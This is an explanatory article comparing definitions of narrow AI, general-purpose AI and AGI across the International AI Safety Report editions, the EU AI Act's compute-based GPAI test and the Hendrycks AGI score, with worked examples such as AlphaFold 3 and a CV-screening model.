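# Narrow AI, general-purpose AI and artificial general intelligence: how they differ and why the difference matters for safety

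## The three categories and where the terms came from

People who work on AI safety usually sort artificial intelligence (AI) into three categories. Narrow AI does one specific task or a few very similar ones, such as ranking search results or telling animal species apart. General-purpose AI can do, or be adapted to do, a wide variety of tasks, and it counts as general-purpose however well or badly it does them. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that equals or surpasses people on all or almost all cognitive tasks, including research, writing and programming.

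These definitions follow the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), which governments agreed to support at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023. A group of 96 experts chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio wrote it, and 30 countries, the OECD, the EU and the UN nominated members of its advisory panel. This broad involvement makes the report a sensible baseline, though a contested one. The Institute for Law & AI's *Concepts in advanced AI governance* reviews 101 definitions of 69 terms for advanced AI and notes that people often use the newer terms interchangeably.

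Bengio's panel warned readers not to confuse general-purpose AI with AGI. Only the definition of AGI includes a standard of skill, so a program that does a hundred kinds of task badly is general-purpose AI but far from AGI. Several products on the market in January 2025 already qualified as general-purpose AI, whereas the panel described AGI as a possible future technology. It added that AGI has no universal definition. This had become a practical difficulty by September 2026, when OpenAI suggested that AGI had arrived or was imminent with its new model, Astra. Musser replied in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that by some older definitions AGI had arrived several years earlier, while by others AI still lacks essential faculties.

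The panel left narrow AI out of its scope because general-purpose AI was advancing fastest and researchers understood its risks less well. It did not rank narrow AI as safer, and it listed biased hiring decisions, car crashes and harmful treatment recommendations among the harms narrow systems can cause. Later documents make the same distinction. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) keeps the "wide variety of tasks" wording. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda that more than 100 people discussed at a meeting in May, uses the same definition and excludes self-driving cars as narrow systems. Someone who read only these scope statements could conclude that narrow AI is not a safety topic.

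### Models and systems

A model is a trained program that turns inputs into outputs. Bengio's panel compared it to an engine. A system is a product that combines one or more models with other components, such as a user interface or a content filter. GPT-4 is a model, and the ChatGPT app is a system.

The panel then applied "general-purpose" to each. A model qualifies if it can do a wide variety of tasks, or could do them after adaptation. Adaptation includes fine-tuning (further training on a much smaller set of data), careful wording of the instructions, and building the model into larger software. A system qualifies if it is based on a general-purpose model. Suppose a company fine-tunes a language model until it mainly answers questions about tax forms. Under the panel's definition, the model and the product are both still general-purpose, because the label depends on what the model can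 do, not what the company sells it for. Lawmakers and other researchers have defined the term differently.

The distinction matters for safety because some protections are part of the system but not the model. A content filter can stop a model from giving an answer, but anyone who obtains the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its output) can run it without the filter. Other components can add abilities, as when developers connect a language model that is poor at arithmetic to a calculator app. So testing the model alone can make the finished product seem more or less dangerous than it is, depending on what developers have added.

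### Breadth, performance and autonomy

The categories are based on three separate scales. Breadth, also called generality, is how many different kinds of task a system can do. Performance is how well it does a given task, usually compared with people. Autonomy is how far it acts towards a goal without a person directing each step.

A pocket calculator, as Musser points out, is superhuman but narrow. Nobody can match it at long multiplication, but it can do nothing outside arithmetic. It also has almost no autonomy, since it does nothing until someone presses the keys. Early language models were clumsy but broad. GPT-2, the most advanced of them in 2019, could not reliably produce a coherent paragraph and could not always count to ten, yet it would attempt a story, a summary or a translation.

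Language models gained this breadth from training on a single task, predicting the next word of a text. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google whom Musser interviewed, argues that this task is special because doing it well requires learning grammar and a great deal about the world. He also holds that AGI arrived with language models. That claim holds only if breadth alone makes something AGI. It fails under the baseline definition because GPT-2 was far worse than people at nearly everything it did.

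Autonomy varies independently of the other two. A self-driving car is narrow, but it steers through traffic without a person choosing each turn. A chatbot that answers one question and stops is broad but has little autonomy. Developers can use the model behind that chatbot, possibly without changing it, to build an AI agent, a system that makes plans and carries out many steps towards a goal with little or no human oversight. Autonomy therefore depends heavily on how people build and deploy the system, whereas breadth depends more on the model itself.

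The best-known attempt to turn these scales into a grid is *Position*, a Google DeepMind paper by Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), better known as "Levels of AGI". The grid's two axes are performance, which the paper calls depth, and breadth. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) summarise the levels for general systems in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*. "Emerging" is followed by "Competent", which requires performance at the 50th percentile of skilled adults across most tasks. "Expert" requires the 90th percentile, "Virtuoso" the 99th, and "Superhuman" means better than every human. The same names apply to narrow systems, so AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, is "Virtuoso Narrow AI". The general systems of about 2024 reached only "Emerging".

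Morris and colleagues' framework grades autonomy on its own set of levels. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a comparison of ways to judge claims about AGI, explains that they treat autonomy as a feature of how people and the system interact, and do not require it for any level of performance or breadth. In principle, a system could reach the top levels of both and still act only when asked. The paper also criticizes the framework for leaving it partly unclear how percentiles translate into levels.

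Breadth is divided more crudely, into just narrow and general. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel objected to this and proposed five degrees of generality. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes these degrees as depending on the range of tasks an agent has mastered. Their objection seems right, because a program that handles twenty related chemistry tasks is broader than a calculator and narrower than a chatbot, and a two-way split hides the difference.

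### Where the terms came from

The oldest of the terms, "strong" and "weak" AI, concerned minds rather than tasks. John Searle (1980) drew the distinction in *Minds, brains, and programs*. Weak AI is the view that computers are a powerful tool for studying the mind, for instance by letting researchers state and test hypotheses more rigorously. Strong AI is the view that "the appropriately programmed computer really is a mind" and literally understands things.

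The philosopher John Searle coined the term "strong AI" for a view he opposed. In his Chinese room thought experiment, a person who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following written rules for manipulating symbols. The answers look fluent, but the person understands none of them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* traces the argument to the claims that brains cause minds and that syntax (handling symbols by their form) is not enough for semantics (grasping what they mean). The argument doesn't limit what a machine can do, because Searle's objection would stand even if the room's answers were flawless.

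The earliest known use of the phrase "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper about arms races. Gubrud, then at the University of Maryland, prepared it for the Fifth Foresight Conference on Molecular Nanotechnology. He feared that self-replicating molecular machines and advanced AI would destabilise relations between military powers. The paper is usually dated to 1997, which is consistent with its latest references, also from that year.

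Gubrud defined "advanced artificial general intelligence" as systems that would rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, and that would acquire general knowledge and reason with it. They could take over in essentially any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need a human mind, from managing a mine to planning a battle. Gubrud added that the systems need not be conscious. To Gubrud, they mattered because they could replace people, who had held back arms production and fighting because they get tired, make mistakes and resist being sent into senseless wars.

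The related term "superintelligence" dates from the same years. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, first written in 1997, the philosopher Bostrom (1998) defined a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including scientific creativity and social skills. The definition left open what it would be made of and whether it would have experiences. In Bostrom's view, companies and the scientific community did not qualify because they are not intellects and do many things worse than one person can. The scientific community cannot hold a conversation, for example. On the scales, superintelligence has roughly the same breadth as AGI but requires far higher performance. Musser found that everyday use has lately blurred the two terms.

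The term AGI became common after it was coined a second time. Goertzel, in *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, recalls editing a book with Cassio Pennachin in about 2002 on AI with broad abilities at the human level and beyond. Their working title, "Real AI", seemed too controversial, so Goertzel emailed friends for alternatives, and Shane Legg, an AI researcher who had worked for Goertzel, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Someone pointed out Gubrud's earlier use only some years later. Goertzel dates the published book to 2005, while IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?* credits Goertzel with popularising the term in 2007. Legg later co-founded DeepMind and co-wrote "Levels of AGI".

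"Narrow AI" is harder to date. According to Goertzel, the inventor Ray Kurzweil was already using "strong AI" for roughly what AGI now means, with "narrow AI" as its opposite. Goertzel and Pennachin disliked the pairing because the natural opposite of "strong" is "weak", which seemed the wrong word for a chess program as good as IBM's Deep Blue, and because Searle had already given "strong AI" another meaning in philosophy. Goertzel also had doubts about "general", since no real intelligence is good at every kind of problem, and he later offered a formal definition that separated how general an intelligence is from how great it is.

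The second objection still matters because many people treat "strong AI" and AGI as synonyms. *General-purpose artificial intelligence* (Madiega, 2023), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, does this too. Searle's strong AI is the claim that the right program would give a computer genuine understanding, while AGI refers to what a system can do. A follower of Searle might therefore expect AGI within a few years and still think strong AI is false. Tests of what a system can do bear directly on whether it is AGI, but the Chinese room was meant to show that good answers alone cannot establish understanding. Gubrud and Bostrom explicitly set consciousness aside, and Morris and colleagues likewise look at what a system achieves, not the process behind it.

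"General-purpose AI" entered EU lawmaking as a problem of legal drafting. The European Commission proposed its AI Act on 21 April 2021 with no specific provisions on general-purpose AI, as Madiega notes. The draft assigned its strictest duties according to a system's intended purpose, which suited systems with many possible purposes poorly. Slovenia, which then chaired the Council of the EU, where national governments negotiate EU laws, added a new title on such systems to the draft. The change appears in the Council's progress report of 22 November 2021, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*.

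At first the new category worked as an exemption. Under the compromise text, which the advocacy group Open Future summarised in *Slovenian presidency proposal to exclude GPAI from scope* (2021), selling or using a general-purpose system would not in itself trigger any of the Act's requirements. A company that put such a system on the market for a specific purpose would take on the duties of a provider. France chaired the Council the following spring, and its text of 13 May 2022 deleted the exemption and placed some requirements on general-purpose systems that customers might put to high-risk uses. Open Future covered that text in *French presidency proposal to include GPAI in scope* (2022). The final Act has a separate legal category for general-purpose AI models.

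The meaning of "general-purpose AI" also shifted. The Slovenian text gave image and speech recognition, pattern detection and translation as examples of general-purpose functions. A program that only transcribes speech is useful in hospitals, courts and call centres, but it does one task, so it is narrow by the baseline definition. By March 2023, Madiega was applying the phrase to models such as GPT-4, which do many tasks.

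## Where narrow AI ends and general-purpose AI begins

A chess program is narrow and a chatbot is general-purpose by every definition in common use. Cases in between are harder to classify, such as a model that predicts the shapes of molecules or a chatbot model that a company has retrained to do one office job. People classify these cases by how developers trained the model, what it can do, or what someone uses it for, often without saying which standard they mean.

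### Training, ability and use

In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio's panel described narrow AI as AI "trained to perform a specific task", with a correspondingly limited body of knowledge. Developers can apply this standard before anyone has tested the model, since they chose the data and the training goal. Taken literally, though, it makes language models narrow, because they too learn from one task, predicting the next word. The real difference is how varied the data are, and the panel didn't say how much variety is enough to make a model general-purpose.

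The panel switched to ability when it defined general-purpose AI. A model trained for one purpose that turned out to be good at many would fit both definitions. Ability is closer to what matters for safety, because people can misuse or over-trust whatever a model can do, whether or not its developers planned it. But applying this standard means counting tasks, and tasks have no natural unit. For example, translating from French and translating from German could be one task or two.

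The EU AI Act's strict duties for high-risk systems depend on a system's "intended purpose", meaning the use the provider intends according to its instructions, sales materials and technical documents. *EU AI Act News* (2026), an update from the law firm Mayer Brown, explains that under draft European Commission guidance, a system with many purposes would count as intended for high-risk uses if its provider presents it as broadly applicable and does not exclude those uses. A provider could therefore change a system's legal position by rewriting a brochure, without changing the model. Intended purpose is a sensible basis for deciding who owes which duties, but a poor measure of how general a system is.

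In *A Proposal for a Definition of General Purpose Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2023), Carlos Gutierrez and colleagues tried to combine training and ability in one definition. Under their definition, a general-purpose system can do, or adapt to do, a range of distinct tasks, including some for which nobody intentionally and specifically trained it. The training condition would exclude a program that merely bundled a separately built chess engine, translator and spam filter. It also points to what makes general-purpose systems hard to test. Developers often do not fix the uses of these systems in advance and restrict them only lightly, which complicates risk assessment, according to the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024), the interim edition of the Safety Report. But the condition is difficult to apply when the training data include much of the internet,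 because it is then hard to say which tasks the developers did not specifically train for.

### Three editions of the Safety Report

The Safety Report (third edition, Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) has kept the same core idea since 2024 but changed how it treats borderline cases.

| | May 2024 | January 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic test for a model | Can do a wide variety of tasks, or could after adaptation | The same | Can do a variety of tasks and is not specialised for one function or domain |
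| General model adapted to one job | A system counts even if its model is a specialised descendant of a general one | The adapted model itself still counts | No rule in the definition |
| Breadth within one field | Counts, for example in structural biology | Counts if the tasks are "sufficiently distinct" | AlphaFold 3 counts because researchers can adapt it to other tasks |
| AGI | Not to be confused with general-purpose AI, "a much weaker concept" | Not to be confused with general-purpose AI; no universal definition | Defined in the glossary, without a warning |
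| Narrow AI | Out of scope, but can pose significant risks | The same | Defined in the glossary, without a warning |

The first two editions used different rules for adapted models. In 2024, a product counted as general-purpose AI if its model was derived from a general-purpose one, even though the interim report called the derived model "specialised". In 2025, the panel stopped treating the derived model as a different kind of thing and counted it as general-purpose itself. Most products are classified the same way under both rules. The 2026 definition does not settle how to classify adapted models, and the glossary makes the question harder. It defines narrow AI as AI "designed" for one task or a few similar ones, and general-purpose AI as AI that *can* perform a variety of tasks. A chatbot model that a company has redesigned for one task can meet both definitions if it can still do a variety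 of others.

The table also makes the status of single-field models look more settled than it is. The 2025 introduction counts a model that works only in structural biology as general-purpose, but the glossary of the same edition describes general-purpose AI as performing tasks "across various domains". In 2026 the main definition excludes models that specialise in one domain, yet a table a page later lists AlphaFold 3 as general-purpose.

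The 2026 glossary contains neither warning. The 2025 glossary entry on AGI had no warning either, because the panel had put it in the introduction, but in 2026 it is also missing from the scope note and the section that defines general-purpose AI. The new glossary refers readers from general-purpose AI to narrow AI "for contrast" but not to AGI, which it now calls "hypothetical" instead of "potential future AI". Readers have to compare the entries on general-purpose AI and AGI to notice that only one of them sets a standard of skill. The new glossary's examples of narrow AI, such as playing chess, are much milder than the harms listed in the earlier introductions.

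### The EU test, step by step

Lawmakers needed a more precise boundary, because companies need to know whether the law applies to them. Article 3(63) of the EU AI Act defines a legal category of general-purpose AI (GPAI) models. A GPAI model must display "significant generality" and be "capable of competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks", however the provider markets it. Other developers must also be able to build it into a variety of systems. The definition excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before release. As an illustration, the article mentions models trained on large amounts of data by self-supervision, where the correct answers come from the data itself, such as the next word in a text. A model could qualify without being trained this way.

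Article 3(63) requires a model to be able to perform tasks "competently," a standard GPT-2 would probably not meet. The definition used by Bengio's panel sets no standard of skill, so it covers GPT-2.

The definition still does not tell a company whether its own model qualifies. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) therefore add a simpler check. The Commission thought it unworkable to list the tasks a model must perform, and instead chose two facts that a developer can easily establish. A model should count as a GPAI model if:

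- its training compute is greater than 10^23 FLOP; and
- it can generate language, as text or speech, or can generate images or video from text.

Computer code counts as text. The Commission singled out language because models can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and no other kind of output brings such a wide range of abilities. It also included image and video generators because they can produce a wide range of visual content, though it acknowledged that they usually do fewer things than language models.

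The compute figure comes from recital 98 in the Act's preamble. Under that recital, a model counts as general if it has at least a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and was trained by self-supervision on a large amount of data. According to the Commission, training a model of that size on a lot of data typically takes about 10^23 FLOP. Compute is convenient because it combines model size and the amount of data into one number.

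The final step allows for exceptions. A model that meets both conditions is still not a GPAI model if it lacks significant generality or cannot competently do a wide range of distinct tasks, and a model that doesn't meet them is one if it has that generality and can do such a range of tasks. In its FAQ on the guidelines, the European Commission says that the criterion is "not an absolute rule" and that only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act. The Commission will still base its enforcement on its own interpretation.

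#### What the Commission leaves out

The guidelines describe several hypothetical models that fall outside the category. Nearly all of them are trained with 10^24 FLOP, ten times the threshold, so they are not excluded for using too little compute.

Models for chess, video games, weather patterns and physical systems fail the first check because they do not generate language or turn text into images or video. Several others pass it but cover too narrow a range of tasks. A transcription model produces text and a text-to-speech model produces speech, but each does only a narrow set of tasks. The Commission says the same of models that generate music with sung lyrics, make sound effects, sharpen images or fill in damaged parts of them. The two image models are an odd choice for this group, because a model that sharpens a photograph starts from an image rather than text and, on a strict reading,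 should fail the first check.

The transcription example reverses the EU's early drafting, in which the Slovenian text offered speech recognition as a typical general-purpose function.

The Commission's music generator example is harder to accept because it treats "generating music" as one task. The Commission reasons that a model that can draw anything a user describes supports many distinct tasks, such as (presumably) advertising, illustration and product design. But a model that can compose anything a user describes could similarly serve films, games, advertising and language lessons. Pictures may have more separate uses than songs, but the guidelines do not show this, and the result depends on how finely someone divides up the work. The Safety Report has the same counting problem, which the compute threshold postpones but does not solve.

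#### Working out the compute

For the most common type of language model, the guidelines accept a simple estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Tokens are the pieces of text, usually words or parts of words, that a model reads in training. The 6 is roughly the number of operations per parameter per token: two to produce a prediction and four to work out how to correct the model afterwards. Take a model with 3 billion parameters and 6 trillion tokens:

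6 × (3 × 10^9) × (6 × 10^12) = 1.08 × 10^23 FLOP

This model is just over the threshold. Training it on 5.5 trillion tokens would have taken 9.9 × 10^22 FLOP, just under the threshold, though users probably wouldn't notice the difference. The Commission also accepts estimates with an error of up to 30 per cent, so an acceptable estimate for this model could be anywhere from about 0.76 × 10^23 to 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP, which includes values on both sides of the threshold.

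Developers who know their hardware better than their token count can instead calculate training compute by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they reached. The guidelines give the example of an image generator with a billion parameters, which took 200,000 chip-hours to train on chips with a peak speed of 300 trillion operations a second. The Commission assumed that the chips ran at half their peak, which gives about 10^23 FLOP.

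Training compute is a rough guide to a model's breadth, as the Commission's own examples show. A language model with 3.8 billion parameters used 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP, below the 10^23 threshold, because it was trained on only 3.3 trillion tokens. A model with 600 million parameters used 1.3 × 10^23, above the threshold, because it was trained on 36 trillion. Another model reached 1.5 × 10^23 by training on the same 61 billion tokens 164 times, though a single pass would have taken less than 10^21. Repetition can improve a model, but it adds no new subject matter, and the formula still counts every pass in full.

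The threshold can also miss broad models. A developer may train a small model to imitate a larger one, a technique called distillation, and the compute used to train the larger model does not count toward the small model's total. Training also takes less compute over time. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* estimated that training became between 1.5 and 3 times more efficient each year. At that rate, developers could match a 10^23 FLOP model from July 2025 a year later with roughly 3 to 7 × 10^22 FLOP, which is below the threshold. The exception for broad models below the threshold is meant to cover such cases, but someone has to identify them first.

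#### Where the number came from and whether it has changed

The Commission raised its threshold from 10^22 FLOP in the consultation paper to 10^23 in the final text, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the drafts. The Commission explained that several of its original reference models had used less than 10^23 FLOP, but that universities and non-profit groups had trained them purely for research, so it decided they did not represent the models the Act should cover. That is a sensible reason for a regulator, but it concerns who builds models and why, and does not show that models below 10^23 FLOP are narrow.

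Many models reach even the higher figure. Around the time of the guidelines' release, The Stack's article *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* reported that the research group Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models trained with that much compute, and another 126 that might have been.

The threshold was still 10^23 FLOP on 30 July 2026, when Mayer Brown published its update. The Commission's guidelines on general-purpose AI have probably not been revised, although the firm dates them to 28 April 2026 in one place and 18 July 2026 in another. The July date looks like a slip of one year, since the official download page for the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) gives the date as 18 July 2025 and mentions no revision. Mayer Brown also lists no change to the definition of a GPAI model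 under the Digital Omnibus, a 2026 law that amends the AI Act. The Commission has said that it may revise its approach as technology and the market develop, and that it might one day use benchmarks, or standard tests of ability, to decide what counts as a GPAI model.

### AlphaFold: broad within one science

People who work on the same policy questions disagree about whether AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's family of models for predicting the structure of proteins and other molecules, is narrow or general-purpose. In January 2025, Bengio's panel listed AlphaFold 3 with GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro as examples of the most advanced general-purpose AI. Anthony Aguirre's essay *Keep the Future Human*, from the same year, lists AlphaFold as narrow. But Aguirre also co-wrote the definition by Gutierrez and colleagues, under which AlphaFold 3 could reasonably count as general-purpose.

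Bengio and colleagues give the fullest reason for the general-purpose label. Models trained to predict protein structure also help predict how proteins interact, find where small molecules bind, and design cyclic peptides (short protein-like chains that form a ring). A biochemist would call these different tasks, though to most other people they look like variations on the single task of working out how molecules fit together. The same edition seems to use both labels, since its glossary describes AI tools for biology and chemistry as "specialised AI models".

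The argument's weakness is that it relies heavily on adaptation. Researchers can adapt almost any large neural network to a new task. A model that learned to classify animals in photographs can, with further training, learn to sort medical scans, yet the 2026 glossary gives classifying animals as an example of narrow AI. If adaptability alone makes a model general-purpose, very few models are narrow. The definition needs a limit on how much adaptation is allowed, and none of the three editions sets one.

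The EU criterion gives a different answer from the Safety Report. AlphaFold 3 predicts the three-dimensional structure of molecules. It does not generate language, or images or video from text, so it fails the Commission's check however much compute went into its training. The guidelines do not mention AlphaFold 3, but they exclude their closest example, the model of weather or physical systems. AlphaFold 3 could qualify only under the exception for unusually broad models, and only if the Commission accepted that several tasks in structural biology make up a "wide range". Evo 2, a DNA model that the 2026 Safety Report lists beside AlphaFold 3, is a closer call because it generates sequences of letters. But these sequences do not fit the Commission's reason for counting language, because nobody can use them to hold a conversation or reason about other subjects.

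AlphaFold 3 is better described as "broad within one science" than as narrow or general-purpose. The label still matters, because it determines whether a group that studies only general-purpose AI will examine biological models and their possible misuse.

### A self-driving car

The conventional self-driving car is a much easier case. Its developers train it to drive, it can only drive, and its owner uses it for driving. It has to recognise pedestrians, predict what other cars will do and plan a path, but these are parts of one task, just as spelling is part of writing a letter. Its output is steering and braking, so it also fails the EU check on language, images and video. It is narrow by all three standards, none of which depends on the danger of a crash.

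AI that controls a robot's movement can be general-purpose. Both full editions of the Safety Report list "robotics and navigation systems" among the types of general-purpose AI, with examples such as PaLM-E, which combines language with robot control.

New designs may make self-driving cars harder to classify. In 2024 researchers at Waymo, a self-driving car company, described EMMA, an experimental driving model that is built on Google's Gemini and expresses its planned path as text. By the interim report's ancestry rule, a car that ran on such a model would be a general-purpose system, even if it only drove. By the standard of use, it would be as narrow as any other car. Safety engineers would want to know whether the broad training had left the model with abilities or weaknesses that a model trained only on driving would lack, and they could not learn this from either label.

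### A chatbot model that only sorts CVs

Suppose a company fine-tunes the 3-billion-parameter model from the calculation above to sort job applications by scoring each CV. The product is narrow in its use, but its training was mixed, since a long period of broad training came before a short period of narrow training. Whether its abilities are narrow depends on whether we test the product or the model inside it. The product can only score CVs, but the model may still be able to write essays for anyone with direct access to it, and further fine-tuning could probably restore much of the ability it had lost.

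The 2025 rule that such a model "still counts" is therefore a reasonable precaution, because the model may have kept abilities that the product's label would hide. The rule is less convincing when tests show that the model can no longer do anything else. The interim report itself notes that limiting a system to a specific use can reduce the risk of unforeseen failures and malicious use, and developers get no credit for this under a classification that ignores the limit.

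EU law avoids some of this difficulty by judging the model and the product separately. The original model remains a GPAI model when someone builds it into another product. The company that fine-tuned it becomes the provider of a new GPAI model only if it changed the model significantly. The Commission's indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. In this example, a third is 3.6 × 10^22 FLOP. By the same formula, the company would have to train the model on 2 trillion tokens, or two billion CVs of a thousand tokens each, which is far more than any recruiter will use. The Commission admits that few modifications currently meet the test and describes it as mainly forward-looking.

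However, the one-third rule measures the compute used to modify a model, and even a small amount of fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour considerably. A company might use a few thousand examples to teach the model to prefer certain schools or career paths. It would still be a GPAI model, but the change could affect who gets an interview.

The other part of the law applies according to how the product is used. According to Mayer Brown, the draft guidance of May 2026 treats the screening and ranking of applicants as high-risk, including a matching tool whose scores are the main input to the decision. A tool that finds discriminatory wording in a job advertisement would not be high-risk, even though the same language model could power both tools. A simple statistical formula that scored CVs would, if it counted as AI under the Act, be high-risk for the same reason as the fine-tuned chatbot.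 In hiring, then, the strictness of the law depends on the software's task, regardless of its breadth.

### Degrees of breadth

Cases like these support Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's five degrees of generality, which start from systems that do a single task. A chess engine would be at the bottom of such a scale, with a conventional self-driving car slightly above it. AlphaFold 3 would rank somewhat higher, an image generator probably higher still, and a modern chatbot well above them all.

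Measuring generality in degrees still requires counting tasks, and a scale with five levels has four boundaries to dispute instead of one. Degrees are also hard to write into law, because a company either has a duty or does not. The EU has a second, higher threshold of 10^25 FLOP, above which it presumes that a GPAI model poses "systemic risk", but that threshold is meant to identify the most capable models, and a model can become more capable without becoming broader.

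The degrees are more useful for people who test models. Evaluators can list most of what a driving model might be asked to do. For a protein model, specialists could list the main tasks and then look for others that it handles unexpectedly well. A list of tasks for a chatbot would never be anywhere near complete, so its evaluators have to test a sample of tasks and keep monitoring the model after release.

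## What AGI means: the main definitions

Unlike general-purpose AI, AGI implies a standard of skill, but people who use the term disagree about which skills count, how high the standard should be, and whether humans are the right comparison. Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology site, lists four incompatible standards: economic value for OpenAI, learning efficiency for the AI researcher François Chollet, a profile of mental abilities for Google DeepMind, and faster scientific research for Anthropic. DeepMind researchers also grade systems by level, and definitions from an older mathematical tradition don't compare systems with humans.

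### The range of human mental abilities

The most detailed definition comes from *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025). It counts an AI as AGI if its mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a "well-educated adult". The paper's 33 authors include Yoshua Bengio and Gary Marcus, a well-known sceptic about language models.

To make the definition measurable, Hendrycks and colleagues used the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human intelligence. Psychologists built this theory from over a century of factor analysis, a statistical method that looks for groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well. The theory puts general intelligence at the top, broad abilities below it, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom. Hendrycks and colleagues chose ten broad abilities and gave each one 10 points out of 100.

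| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning (solving unfamiliar problems) | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory (holding information in mind) | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage (learning from experience) | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval (recalling facts without inventing them) | 4 | 4 |
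| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **AGI score** | **27%** | **57%** |

Each ability divides into smaller parts. On-the-spot reasoning is worth 10 points: 2 for deduction, 4 for induction, 2 for working out what other people believe, 1 for planning and 1 for adapting to unstated rules. GPT-5 scored 7, losing 2 points on induction and 1 on adapting to unstated rules. Some of the weights are odd. Planning is worth 1 point, the same as moving a mouse pointer quickly, although it surely matters far more to anyone worried about what an AI agent might do.

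The paper describes the tasks and gives examples instead of setting a fixed exam, and it leaves graders to use the best tests available at the time. This makes it harder for a company to raise its score by training on the questions, but two careful graders could arrive at different totals.

*AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) explains where GPT-5 lost points. Many of the losses involved vision. On visual puzzles from a standard IQ test, leading models scored 15 to 40 points higher when given a description in words instead of the picture, so their weakness was probably in seeing the puzzles, not in reasoning about them. GPT-5 also made up answers to more than 30% of the questions on SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts.

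The zero for memory storage has a different cause. Developers freeze a model's weights after training, so the model does not learn from its conversations as a new employee learns on the job. Developers can partly hide this by putting a long record of earlier work into the model's input. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and argue that this one breaks down on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context.

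These scores are out of date. The 57% score belongs to a model released in August 2025, so it doesn't show the current state of AI. In August 2026 the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still showed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, from November 2026, still used the 2025 figures. Khoja gave a 50% chance that a company would release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. In a later note on Khoja and Hiscott's article, Khoja wrote that newer models had strengthened this view.

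#### What the score leaves out

The definition covers only mental abilities, not movement or touch, and is not meant to predict whether a system could do a job. Its scores also stop at the human level. GPT-5 already had full marks in mathematics, so a model that solves a famous open problem cannot score higher in that subject. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) discusses a result of this kind that OpenAI announced in September 2026, an internal model's proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem about fluid flow.

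The human level is also higher than the phrase "well-educated adult" suggests. Hendrycks and colleagues explain that 100% represents someone who has mastered everything on the list, not just someone with a degree. Many graduates would presumably score below 100%.

Hendrycks and colleagues do not include autonomy in their definition either. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* points out that they never state whether it is enough for a system to perform well when someone prompts it. The paper also raises a harder problem with their tests. Psychologists have checked that the tests measure certain abilities in people, but this does not establish that they measure the same abilities in machines. For example, a person who can recite a list of twenty words probably has a good memory in general, but a language model may be able to do so only because the list is in its input.

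#### Adding up the scores

The AGI score is an arithmetic mean, so strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another:

(90 + 100 + 100 + 70 + 40 + 0 + 40 + 40 + 60 + 30) / 10 = 57%

Hendrycks and colleagues warn that the total score can be misleading. A system could score 90% overall but 0% on memory storage, a kind of amnesia that would severely limit what it could do. They recommend publishing all ten scores with the total.

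A geometric mean is much stricter. To calculate it, we multiply the ten scores together and take the tenth root. One of GPT-5's scores is zero, so its mean is also zero. The drawback is that GPT-4 also gets zero, so the mean doesn't reflect the large improvement between the two models.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, looked for something in between. The idea is that general intelligence requires adequate ability everywhere, because a weak part holds back the rest. Fourati used a family of averages with an adjustable strictness *p*, where s₁ to s₁₀ are the ten scores:

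AGI(p) = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s₁₀^p) / 10)^(1/p)

At *p* = 1 this is the ordinary mean. As *p* approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, and at *p* = −1 it is the harmonic mean, which punishes low scores even more. Fourati calculated the result across the whole range from −1 to 1 and took the average height of the curve. GPT-5 scored 24% and GPT-4 scored 7%. (Fourati started from a total of 58% for GPT-5 instead of 57%, which makes little difference.)

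Fourati's paper also gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16%, although the true value is zero because one of its scores is zero. Fourati replaced that score with about a millionth of full marks to keep the mean from being zero. Replacing it with 1% instead would raise the mean to about 39%, with no change in what GPT-5 can do.

The result also depends on how we divide up the abilities. Older versions of the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory treated storing and retrieving long-term memories as a single ability. GPT-5 would score 20% on that combined ability, the average of 0 and 40. Its ordinary mean over the nine abilities would rise only slightly, to 61%, but its geometric mean would rise from zero to about 54%. Fourati is right that an average can hide a crippling weakness, but a strict formula like the geometric mean is extremely sensitive to how psychologists divide the abilities, and the table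 of ten scores avoids both problems.

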